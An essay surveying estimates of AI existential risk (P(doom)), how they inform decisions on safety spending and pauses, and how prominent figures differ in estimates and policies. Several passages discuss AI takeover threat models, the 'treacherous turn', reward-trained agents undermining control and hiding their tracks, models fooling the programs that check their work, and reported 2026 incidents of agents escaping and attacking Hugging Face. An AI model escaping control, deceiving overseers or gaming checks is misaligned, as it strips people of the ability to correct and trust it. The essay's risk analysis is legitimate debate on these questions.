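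In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the economist Tim Harford asks why people exchange these estimates. He compares some forecasts to small talk, like predicting that Arsenal will win the Champions League, and others to bids for attention. People also forecast to build a reputation, as the early economic forecaster Roger Babson did by heavily advertising his predictions that came true. Someone with a poor motive for stating a number can still be right.

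Harford's better argument is that even a correct number may be of little use. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't seriously considered that people might get that power from laptops and games consoles instead of mainframes, so an accurate forecast would not have saved them. Likewise, a government that knew P(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to guard against an engineered virus, a runaway research project or a war.

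### Ignorance is not safety

None of these criticisms implies that the risk is small, though people often draw that conclusion. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that existential risk from AI was a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that "we should take the plunge".

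Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The lack of past cases wouldn't reassure anyone. If killing everyone were one item on a list of a hundred things the aliens might want, along with buying uranium and spreading their religion, its chance wouldn't be 1%, because the items aren't equally likely and someone could always add more. Arguments from history don't help much either. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but Alexander counters that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.

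Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% chance. The same person could be equally uncertain that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone much better off, and that it will change very little. Only one of these can come true, so they can't each have a 50% chance. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which was also the problem with the list of alien motives. Any useful estimate has to come from thinking about AI, as Alexander's own estimate of 33% did at the time.

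Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act, but only through policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, so they don't commit the fallacy outright. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. This is a good objection, and they leave the argument for their claim to a later instalment. Englander also thought that policies should be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

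A government that declines to act is also relying on a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and would cost a hundredth as much as the catastrophe. On a simple comparison of costs, the precaution is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. Officials who refuse it are acting as though the risk is lower. If they have to state their estimate, other people can at least argue with it.

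Words like "distant" and "optimistic" make such arguments hard to have. Alexander pointed out that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways, and they would reserve the label "techno-optimistic" for a figure about a thousand times smaller. But Khan's number exposed the disagreement, since they might have taken her for an ally if she had only called herself an optimist.

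Hickman (2024) defended assigning probabilities to rare and unique events in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and so had a professional interest in the answer. One of Hickman's reasons is accountability, since published forecasts let people see who is consistently right about AI progress. That works for progress, but a good record there is little evidence that someone can forecast extinction.

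### When a rough figure is enough

Some decisions don't require a precise P(doom). Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, it would save about eight million expected lives, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the reduction in risk. This is the same whether the risk falls from 1% to 0.9% or from 20% to 19.9%. If the programme costs $80 billion, it costs about $10,000 per expected life saved in both cases.

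The starting risk does matter if the programme removes a fixed share of it. Removing a tenth of a 1% risk again saves eight million expected lives, but removing a tenth of a 20% risk saves 160 million, at $500 each. A government willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life would fund the programme in both cases, and at any starting risk above 0.001%, so an optimist at 1% and a pessimist at 20% could vote for the same budget. If David Thorstad's 0.00002% estimate were applied here, each expected life would cost $500 million, which is too much for that government to fund the programme.

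These sums count only people alive now. If the government also counted a trillion people who might live later, the cost at Thorstad's estimate would fall to about $4 million per expected life saved, and even he would have to approve the spending. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. With large enough stakes, any probability above zero justifies almost any expense, so nobody needs to estimate it carefully.

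The 0.1-point cut, rather than the starting risk, is the least reliable number in the example. Nobody has measured how much any safety programme would reduce the chance of extinction, and surveys of P(doom) don't cover this.

### When the level matters

Hinton's car comparison is misleading if staying at home is also dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He asks how much risk would be worth taking for the sake of people alive today, leaving out future generations.

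In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average if nobody ever builds superintelligence. If someone builds it successfully, they have 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would extend the 40 years only to 60, the limit drops to 33%. Someone with a P(doom) of 50% should therefore favour the launch under the first assumption and oppose it under the second.

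The risk at which average lifespan breaks even is a poor guide to what anyone should accept. At a risk of 96%, almost everyone would be giving up the rest of an ordinary life for a small chance of a very long one. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for extra years being worth less to people who already have many. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He can disagree without invoking future generations, because he is 58 and worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

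People could also wait until superintelligence is safer, so the choice isn't only between launching now and never launching. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths, on the generous assumption that a successful superintelligence would have prevented all of them. With a starting risk of 20%, launching now means 1,600 million expected deaths. Waiting a year means 62 million deaths, and then exposes the remaining 7,938 million people to whatever risk is left. The table shows how far the risk has to fall during the year for waiting to save lives overall.

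| Starting risk | Expected deaths from launching now | Risk must fall below | Share of the risk that a year's work must remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,600 million | 19.4% | 3% |
| 5% | 400 million | 4.3% | 15% |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.2% | 77% |
| 0.5% | 40 million | Impossible | Even removing all of it would not be enough |

If a year's delay for safety work removes a tenth of the risk, it saves lives on balance only if the starting risk is above about 7%. AI researchers gave medians of 5% and 10% to two differently worded questions in the same survey, one below that threshold and one above it. If superintelligence would prevent only half of the 62 million deaths, the threshold drops to just under 4%, and waiting would save lives at either median. Deciding whether to pause therefore requires a much better P(doom) estimate than deciding whether to fund safety research, as well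 as a good estimate of AI's benefits.

Bostrom finds a similar pattern when he counts years of life instead of deaths. Low risks usually favour launching at once and higher ones favour waiting, though usually for less than ten years. A short wait is enough if safety progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. A person who values future generations could justify a much longer delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

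Delaying AI can also change the risk from other sources. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from dangers such as engineered pathogens, so waiting for it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk only if AI's share of it is high. On this view, a P(doom) for AI is not much help without a similar estimate for other existential risks.

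*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the danger within a laboratory that pauses development. Extra research makes later development safer, but the laboratory remains exposed to some risk during the pause. The pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only if the safety gain outweighs that risk. Checking this doesn't require a P(doom), but working out how much the pause would help does. The model adds up the hazard from every stage of development, and in one worked example a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. In a model of this kind, a smaller safety gain that cut a 10% risk to about 5% would cut a 75% risk only to about 74%, because so many other chances of disaster would remain.

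### More useful ways to state a belief

Stating the outcome and the deadline is easy and prevents many misunderstandings. Harford traces this advice to Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts and found that many were too vague to check. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a date and wait. Harford observes that waiting is no use when the forecast is about extinction. A date still helps other people understand the claim.

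A range shows how unsure the speaker is. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI but preferred to present the full range of possible values on the grounds that "means are misleading", which is sometimes true. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39% has an average estimate of 20%. If they had to choose a policy today purely to minimise expected deaths, they should choose the same one as someone who is sure of 20%. But they have far more reason to pay for research into which figure is right and to prefer reversible policies.

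People can check forecasts of smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI models also estimate the chance of AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of losses. These smaller events might reveal something about the larger ones, but the link is weak, since superforecasters think a moderate disaster is more likely than experts do but extinction less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones but warn about badly chosen ones. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of human–machine "intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects.

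People can also take the danger seriously without a number. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* starts from the premises that AI will probably change life on Earth faster than anything before it, and that people find rapid change hard to steer when powerful groups want different things. It concludes only that the result could be very bad for people, and calls talk of a precise P(doom) "distracting at best". The policies it suggests, such as understanding the technology better and keeping the peace, make sense at almost any level of risk. A pause with serious drawbacks makes sense only if the risk is high enough, so anyone deciding on one still needs at least a rough estimate.

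Saying what evidence would change your mind may be more revealing than giving a P(doom) number. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organisation admits to having held a P(doom) of 5–15% "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", without really believing it. The same person used to scoff at the idea that an AI might decide to escape from a laboratory during an evaluation, until the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face made the danger feel real. Nobody could have guessed from "5–15%" that this person found the central scenario ridiculous, or what would change that.

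## How do people who take the risk seriously differ, and why?

People who take AI existential risk seriously disagree widely about how likely a disaster is, but their estimates are a poor guide to what they want done about it. The table lists twelve people, with a recent estimate each has personally stated, the outcome it refers to and the course of action they favour.

| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome and deadline | What they favour |
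| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 99.5% | Published September 2025 | AI kills the reporter he was talking to, no deadline | A worldwide ban on building superintelligence |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Better than even | October 2026 | Humanity has less than ten years left | The same ban |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70–80% | April 2025 | "Doom" in general | An industry-wide pause, then an international agreement |
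| Zvi Mowshowitz, newsletter writer | 70% | September 2025 | "Doom" in general | More time before anyone builds superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly", no deadline | Legislation and a slower frontier, while Anthropic keeps building |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | "Maybe 20%" | November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life within a year | Safeguards that work even on misaligned models |
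| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | July 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic, including through misuse | No superintelligence until it is safe |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% on his own judgement alone | 2024 | An existential catastrophe | No superintelligence until it is safe |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Alignment research inside a leading company |
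| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | Nearer 10% than 1% | November 2026 | AI takes over within a year | A pause in improving algorithms until security and alignment catch up |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | About 1% | Late 2023 | AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe | Continued development without a pause |

The twelve are estimating different things. Christiano's figure covers one year, Hubinger's covers ten and Yudkowsky's has no deadline. Hubinger counts only the death of every human. Shlegeris has a much broader outcome in mind, which many people could survive. In it, you can't go about life normally "because you are dead or enslaved", or because of collateral damage such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

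People who give higher estimates of the risk don't necessarily favor stricter policies. Amodei puts it at 25% and runs a frontier AI company. Christiano gives a lower figure, though it covers only a single year, and he wants companies to stop improving their algorithms for now. What each of them expects to happen on the way to superintelligence helps explain the difference.

### Near-certain doom on the present path

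Yudkowsky and Soares take the most pessimistic position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *IABIED*, an entry on the LessWrong mirror site GreaterWrong, quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not exaggerating for effect.

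Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI systems and can't write goals into them directly. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for eating energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories, which nobody would have predicted just from looking at what evolution rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be at least as surprising, and they think hardly any of the possible goals involve keeping people alive and well.

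Developers can practise on systems too weak to take over, but their methods would have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would be around to correct a mistake. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair in space.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident because they think it is easy to predict that AI would defeat humanity, even though they don't know how or when. In the same way, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. MIRI also argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest.

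The thesis is conditional, so someone could accept it and still expect humanity to survive if they thought governments would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Soares doesn't seem to expect that. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he has not added to his retirement savings for a decade and puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. This is compatible with his earlier estimate of over 90%, which was for ruin within our lifetimes.

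Yudkowsky and Soares think competition between companies makes the problem worse but isn't its root. In a blog post, MIRI (2025) considered a world in which a single project under tight international control does all the frontier research and everyone else has to stop, and still concluded that "by far the likeliest outcome" is that everyone dies. This separates MIRI from most other people who worry about AI risk, many of whom would regard such a project as a great success. MIRI was also pessimistic before the current systems existed. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

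*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists events from the year after the book came out. It reports that Anthropic found a model called Mythos could hack at the level of a national intelligence service, and that OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. These events support the claim that developers can't reliably choose what their systems will pursue. They are weaker evidence for the claim that humanity gets only one try, because people survived these failures and had a chance to learn from them.

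### What sympathetic critics dispute

Scott Alexander shares much of MIRI's worry but is much less certain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he recalls asking MIRI why he should give a grant to it instead of to one of its better-connected rivals, and being told "moral clarity". Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused. They see perhaps a 5%, 15% or 30% chance that AI turns on humanity, and they look for modest measures that would lower it. MIRI regards such measures as far too weak, like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

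William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and puts the risk at 1–10%, disputes the analogy with evolution. Evolution could not test its products in situations that had not arisen yet, but developers can put a model through thousands of invented situations and retrain it when it misbehaves. MacAskill also thinks the book moves too quickly from imperfect goals to murderous ones. A system whose goals differ slightly from what its makers intended might still prefer a safe bargain with them to a risky war.

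The bargain is a real possibility, but it depends on the AI being unsure of winning. An AI with a decisive advantage would gain little by bargaining unless it cared about people or about keeping its word. MacAskill's reply is therefore strongest if AI systems become powerful gradually, and he criticises the book for relying on a sudden jump in ability.

Asterisk's *More Was Possible* is harsher. It says that many of the book's examples don't quite make sense, and that the book's biggest weakness is that both men are "persistently unable to update their priors", a failing Yudkowsky once taught readers to avoid. MIRI did form its main ideas before anyone had trained a large language model, so it is fair to ask what evidence would have changed its mind, though an old argument can still be right.

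### A serious risk that people could still avoid

Paul Christiano has argued with Yudkowsky for more than a decade, usually as the more hopeful of the two. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. This implies a risk of about 11% over the second and third years if the first passes safely. He said the estimates show roughly how big he thinks the problem is and don't come from a precise model.

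By November he sounded more alarmed. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the chance of a takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That may or may not be higher than 4%, which is closer to 1% in percentage points but closer to 10% as a ratio. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and said the takeover risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

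Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can. Half of one-third is about 17%, which would fit "significantly more than 10%" for the coming year. The lower overall figure then reflects some hope that developers will slow down.

Christiano gives two main reasons for concern. AI may soon do all the work of AI research, which could make progress much faster than people can follow. Developers also train agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to undermine human control, seek resources and cover their tracks. He used to treat this second danger as a theoretical possibility, but thinks the incidents of 2026 show it is more than that. If people lose control of a superintelligence, he writes, "most people could die". That is milder than the book's thesis, and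 in 2023 he thought that about half of AI takeovers would leave most people alive.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance of doom at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. The book's thesis has the same condition, so Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone could survive superintelligence, as well as about how soon it might come.

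Hinton's estimates vary partly because he sometimes adjusts them for other people's views. MIRI quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years", and elsewhere saying that the existential risk is more than 50%. The higher number is his own impression. He lowers it to 10–20% because people whose judgement he respects are less worried, much as the blogger Liam Robins lowered his own estimate to allow for the views of superforecasters.

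Bengio gave a simpler explanation in 2023 for his estimate of "around, like, 20 per cent". He thought there was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying those probabilities gives at least 25%, slightly more than his estimate. His number includes deliberate misuse, which Christiano's excludes. It also predates the systems of 2026, so it may no longer be his view.

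### Developers who warn and build

Anthropic continues to develop AI despite Amodei's estimate. It argues that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, so it is better for developers who worry about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Being there lets Anthropic study the most capable models, show rivals which precautions are practical, and speak to governments with some authority.

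Amodei has recently put more weight on slowing down. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's second essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he lists five things he thinks AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has already taken alone. Pacing development means limiting how fast the most capable systems improve, without necessarily stopping their development.

One difficulty with this position is that a safety-minded company can speed up the race it worries about. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing warned that the company "may imminently" meet its internal definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The case for building depends on whether Anthropic's influence on other companies and on governments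 outweighs the pressure it puts on its rivals, and nobody has measured either.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks a leading company can do a lot by itself: it can slow down when necessary, publish evidence about whether its precautions work, and help write safety standards that its rivals also accept. Someone could support that work inside a company while believing that the company shouldn't exist. Christiano doesn't think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he says that joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's practices. He asks outsiders to judge all AI developers by behaviour they can verify.

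### People who expect control to hold

Belrose and Pope, who criticised the counting argument for schemers, think AI will be easier to control than people. They argue that developers can read every number in a neural network, run it as many times as they like in invented situations, and adjust all of it towards the behaviour they want, whereas parents, employers and police can only influence a person from outside. If part of a network's capacity went to secret plotting, training would tend to dismantle that part and reuse it for something that improved performance. In 2023 they put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping control at about 1%, and called it a tail risk worth considering.

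The argument is strongest for plots that don't raise the model's score. Training does not discourage bad behaviour that raises the score, and may strengthen it. The over-persistent agents that attacked Hugging Face may be an example. Developers' access to a network's insides is an advantage, but they still have to recognise which behaviour to reward.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor decline to give a P(doom) estimate. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them and workers had to learn new methods. They distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do little until people give it access to money, machines and computer networks, and people can limit that access. They would rely on monitoring, audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, none of which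 requires knowing whether the AI has good goals. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is important, but OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. The two researchers could reply that this was a security failure that better security would fix. That is plausible for systems no better at hacking than the best human experts, but harder to believe for a system much better than the people defending against it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain that kind of lead in the areas that matter.

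David Dalrymple, a researcher who used to lead a British government programme on provably safe AI, has a low P(doom) for a different reason. The title of a July 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Alignment with Awakening*, gives his estimate as 5%, lower than before. He no longer considers worldwide co-ordination on safe AI plausible, which would make most people on this list more pessimistic. But he thinks AI systems themselves might recognise a shared idea of the good and form coalitions to defend it.

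### How fast could AI improve itself?

Takeoff speed depends on whether AI research speeds up faster than it runs out of easy discoveries. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed at which AI systems do research. If each new improvement of the same size needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long. If the first takes 12 months, the next two will take nine months and just under seven, and even an endless series would finish within four years. If each improvement instead needs three times as much research as the last, the first three will take 12, 18 and 27 months, and there will be no intelligence explosion. A shortage of computing power could also slow progress.

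Christiano thinks the evidence is very uncertain but suggests the loop might be strong enough. If it is, he thinks the first six months after AI fully takes over AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average speed over those years.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could have only one. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

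They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, which by their estimate implies that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple extrapolations from that and other trends gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their more elaborate model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. Before the adjustment, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. An error that large is a reason for some caution about the model's forecasts, though the error was to expect progress to be too slow.

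In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting. He considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027, so his P(doom) of 70% is mostly about later years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo in November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both men thought that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan.

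Their estimates differ by a factor of about two and a half. If they agreed about how dangerous an explosion would be, one would be about two and a half times as worried as the other about the next few years. Yudkowsky's figure is about a hundred times Belrose and Pope's, so disagreement about takeoff speed can't explain most of that gap. Yudkowsky must disagree with Belrose and Pope mainly about what happens when very capable systems arrive.

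### Would failures come in time to learn from them?

Christiano addressed the claim that people get only one try at alignment in 2022, before the book came out. He agreed that they have to get it right the first time it really matters. But he argued that they can still learn by trial and error beforehand, because weaker systems will fail in similar ways and researchers can study those failures, much as they do in any other field.

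The same dispute continued in the comments on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One commenter accepted that conditions where mistakes are survivable differ from conditions where they are fatal, but thought they might be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America will usually work in Australia. In the commenter's view, general arguments about a first try don't show whether the change in conditions would break a particular method.

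MIRI would answer that an ordinary machine can't recognize that its situation has changed, whereas an AI could notice that it had become strong enough to win against humans and then turn on them (the "treacherous turn"). This matters only if the AI has been pursuing a different goal all along. That is a reason to find out what goals models have while they are still weak, but it doesn't show that finding out is impossible.

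The book compares AI researchers to alchemists, who failed for centuries because they lacked the physics they needed. In *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critic objects that safety research doesn't show "the consistent failures of alchemy". But the critic doubts that researchers could build a reasonably robust corrigible system within a year, even if they had a meter that measured corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. On this view, trial and error works if people have enough time. Five years would probably be enough, though it would take at least one major new insight and perhaps two or three.

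The events of 2026 tested whether failures give useful warning. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, the company gave a partial account at the end of July, and METR's investigation showed in late August that things had been much worse. The failures did give warning, but the public learned how serious they were about three months after they began. At the speed Christiano considers possible after full automation, AI would make about four and a half years' worth of algorithmic progress in three months.

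This also explains how Christiano could become so alarmed without adopting Yudkowsky's views. He can still believe that people learn from small failures while doubting that they will have enough time to learn. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one Christiano might have outlined in 2016.

### Can AI help to align AI?

If AI research speeds up enormously, alignment research might speed up too. Christiano thinks better grading of models' work, and fixes for the ways they earn reward without doing the task as intended, will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope, as Patel summarises it, is that AI systems will work out the solution during the intelligence explosion.

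Several weak approaches could add up to a strong one. If four independent methods each had a 30% chance of success, at least one would work about 76% of the time. But the methods probably aren't independent, because they all rely on people being able to tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned. Developers would also have to know which method had worked before relying on it to align a superintelligence.

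The plan is also partly circular. An AI that people can't trust might produce alignment research that serves its own goals, and its human supervisors might not notice. Lifland and colleagues therefore think that using a misaligned AI researcher to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position, and they don't think companies are on track to align such a researcher. Someone more optimistic could answer that checking a proof or an experiment is usually easier than producing it. That is true in much of mathematics and engineering, but less clearly true of claims about how a much more intelligent system would behave once it had real power.

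Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how far people can rely on the good behaviour of present models. Those models mostly seem pleasant. This may be because training has given them decent values, which they might pass on to the systems they help to build. Or it may be because training rewarded pleasant answers, in which case the behaviour could disappear when something else is rewarded more. Dalrymple's hopes depend on the first explanation, and he worries about training that rewards models for fooling the programs that check their work.

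### Could governments agree to stop?

Yudkowsky and Soares support a ban because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so it doesn't matter who builds it or how carefully. In their book, they suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Researchers sympathetic to the book have since drafted an international agreement that would stop dangerous research through legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. They believe it could work if countries adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and that better AI methods could make it less effective.

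The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which Hinton and Bengio signed, calls for a more flexible policy, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A person could sign this while expecting scientists to agree in ten years, or never. People with very different estimates can therefore support the same policy, but they are left to argue later about when to lift the ban.

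Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a simpler measure in December 2025, a moratorium on building new data centres in the United States. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on research, because large data centres are hard to hide. But it would leave existing ones running and wouldn't stop companies from finding better algorithms, the kind of progress that worries Christiano most.

Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that they will otherwise reach the middle of an intelligence explosion, see their models going wrong and be unable to stop, because China could steal the same systems and carry on. A pause is therefore worth more before the explosion than during it. Lifland and colleagues also expect China to be able to steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company trains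 one soon. They want an international agreement to follow the pause.

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred scenario, countries develop AI slowly and build superintelligence only in 2040, once they are confident about alignment. Wennerberg contrasts this with Plan S, in which people shut the technology down, and notes that the group rejects Plan S as unrealistic. Gregory Conti, a conservative writer, would prefer a shutdown, with AI becoming like human cloning, which people could pursue but choose not to. Wennerberg is right that a group can call an outcome unrealistic partly because it doesn't want it. Plan A also needs countries to hold back for more than a decade, so it isn't obviously easier to achieve than Plan S.

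Belrose has argued that a pause would backfire. Alignment researchers need capable models to experiment on, so they would learn less while development was stopped. Less careful countries might take the lead. Companies would keep accumulating chips and ideas, so progress could be more abrupt when the pause ended. The argument about experiments is persuasive against a very long halt but weaker against a short one now, because researchers have hardly begun to understand the models they already have.

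Narayanan and Kapoor object to the concentration of power. They argue that if governments let only a few organisations build advanced AI, a mistake or abuse by any of them would do more damage, and outsiders would find it harder to study the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead strengthen society's defences, for instance by improving computer security and screening for dangerous biological materials. Most people worried about existential risk would welcome both measures, though MIRI would say that neither would stop a superintelligence.

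Kokotajlo and Erdil did agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty with China later. Mowshowitz similarly argues that any plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrives that soon.

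## How do advocates talk about doom, and how do outsiders hear it?

P(doom) began as slang that borrowed the notation of probability theory, where P(x) means the probability of x. The earliest known example is a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. For more than a decade, hardly anyone used the term except rationalists and some AI researchers. They came to use "What's your P(doom)?" as a greeting, partly as a joke and partly to learn quickly what a stranger thought about AI risk.

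Journalists took up P(doom) in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. In July the Australian broadcaster ABC wrote that the term had started as "a dark in-joke", and in December a *New York Times* headline called it a "Grim New A.I. Metric". Company heads now had to be ready to answer when asked for their own estimates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said only that his number is above zero and that the risk is worth researching carefully. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said his is big enough to take seriously. By 2024 the term was familiar enough for an Australian rock band, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, to call its record label p(doom) Records.

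Some people who know the term P(doom) well dislike it. Isaac King posted *Stop talking about p(doom)* on LessWrong in January 2024, when people already often complained that the numbers were ambiguous. One suggestion is that quoting a P(doom) mostly signals that the speaker belongs to a group that has thought seriously about the risk.

### Numbers, jokes and calm voices

Advocates are used to putting numbers on beliefs that other people would leave vague. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the probability of doom as high as 99.999999%, which leaves humanity one chance in 100 million. Some sceptics give numbers too. Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01% and calls it less likely than an asteroid wiping everyone out. The software engineer Grady Booch compared it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into one corner and suffocate him.

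The jokes can be hard for an outsider to interpret. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022. It proposed that people who no longer expected to survive should try to earn humanity some dignity, measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds earns one unit of dignity, whether it raises them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000, which adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival, or from 1:2 to 1:1, which adds about 17 points. The scale gave people a reason to keep working when nothing they did seemed likely to matter. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, and then that it is a preview of what he might have to say later. A regular reader of LessWrong would have understood that he meant most of it.

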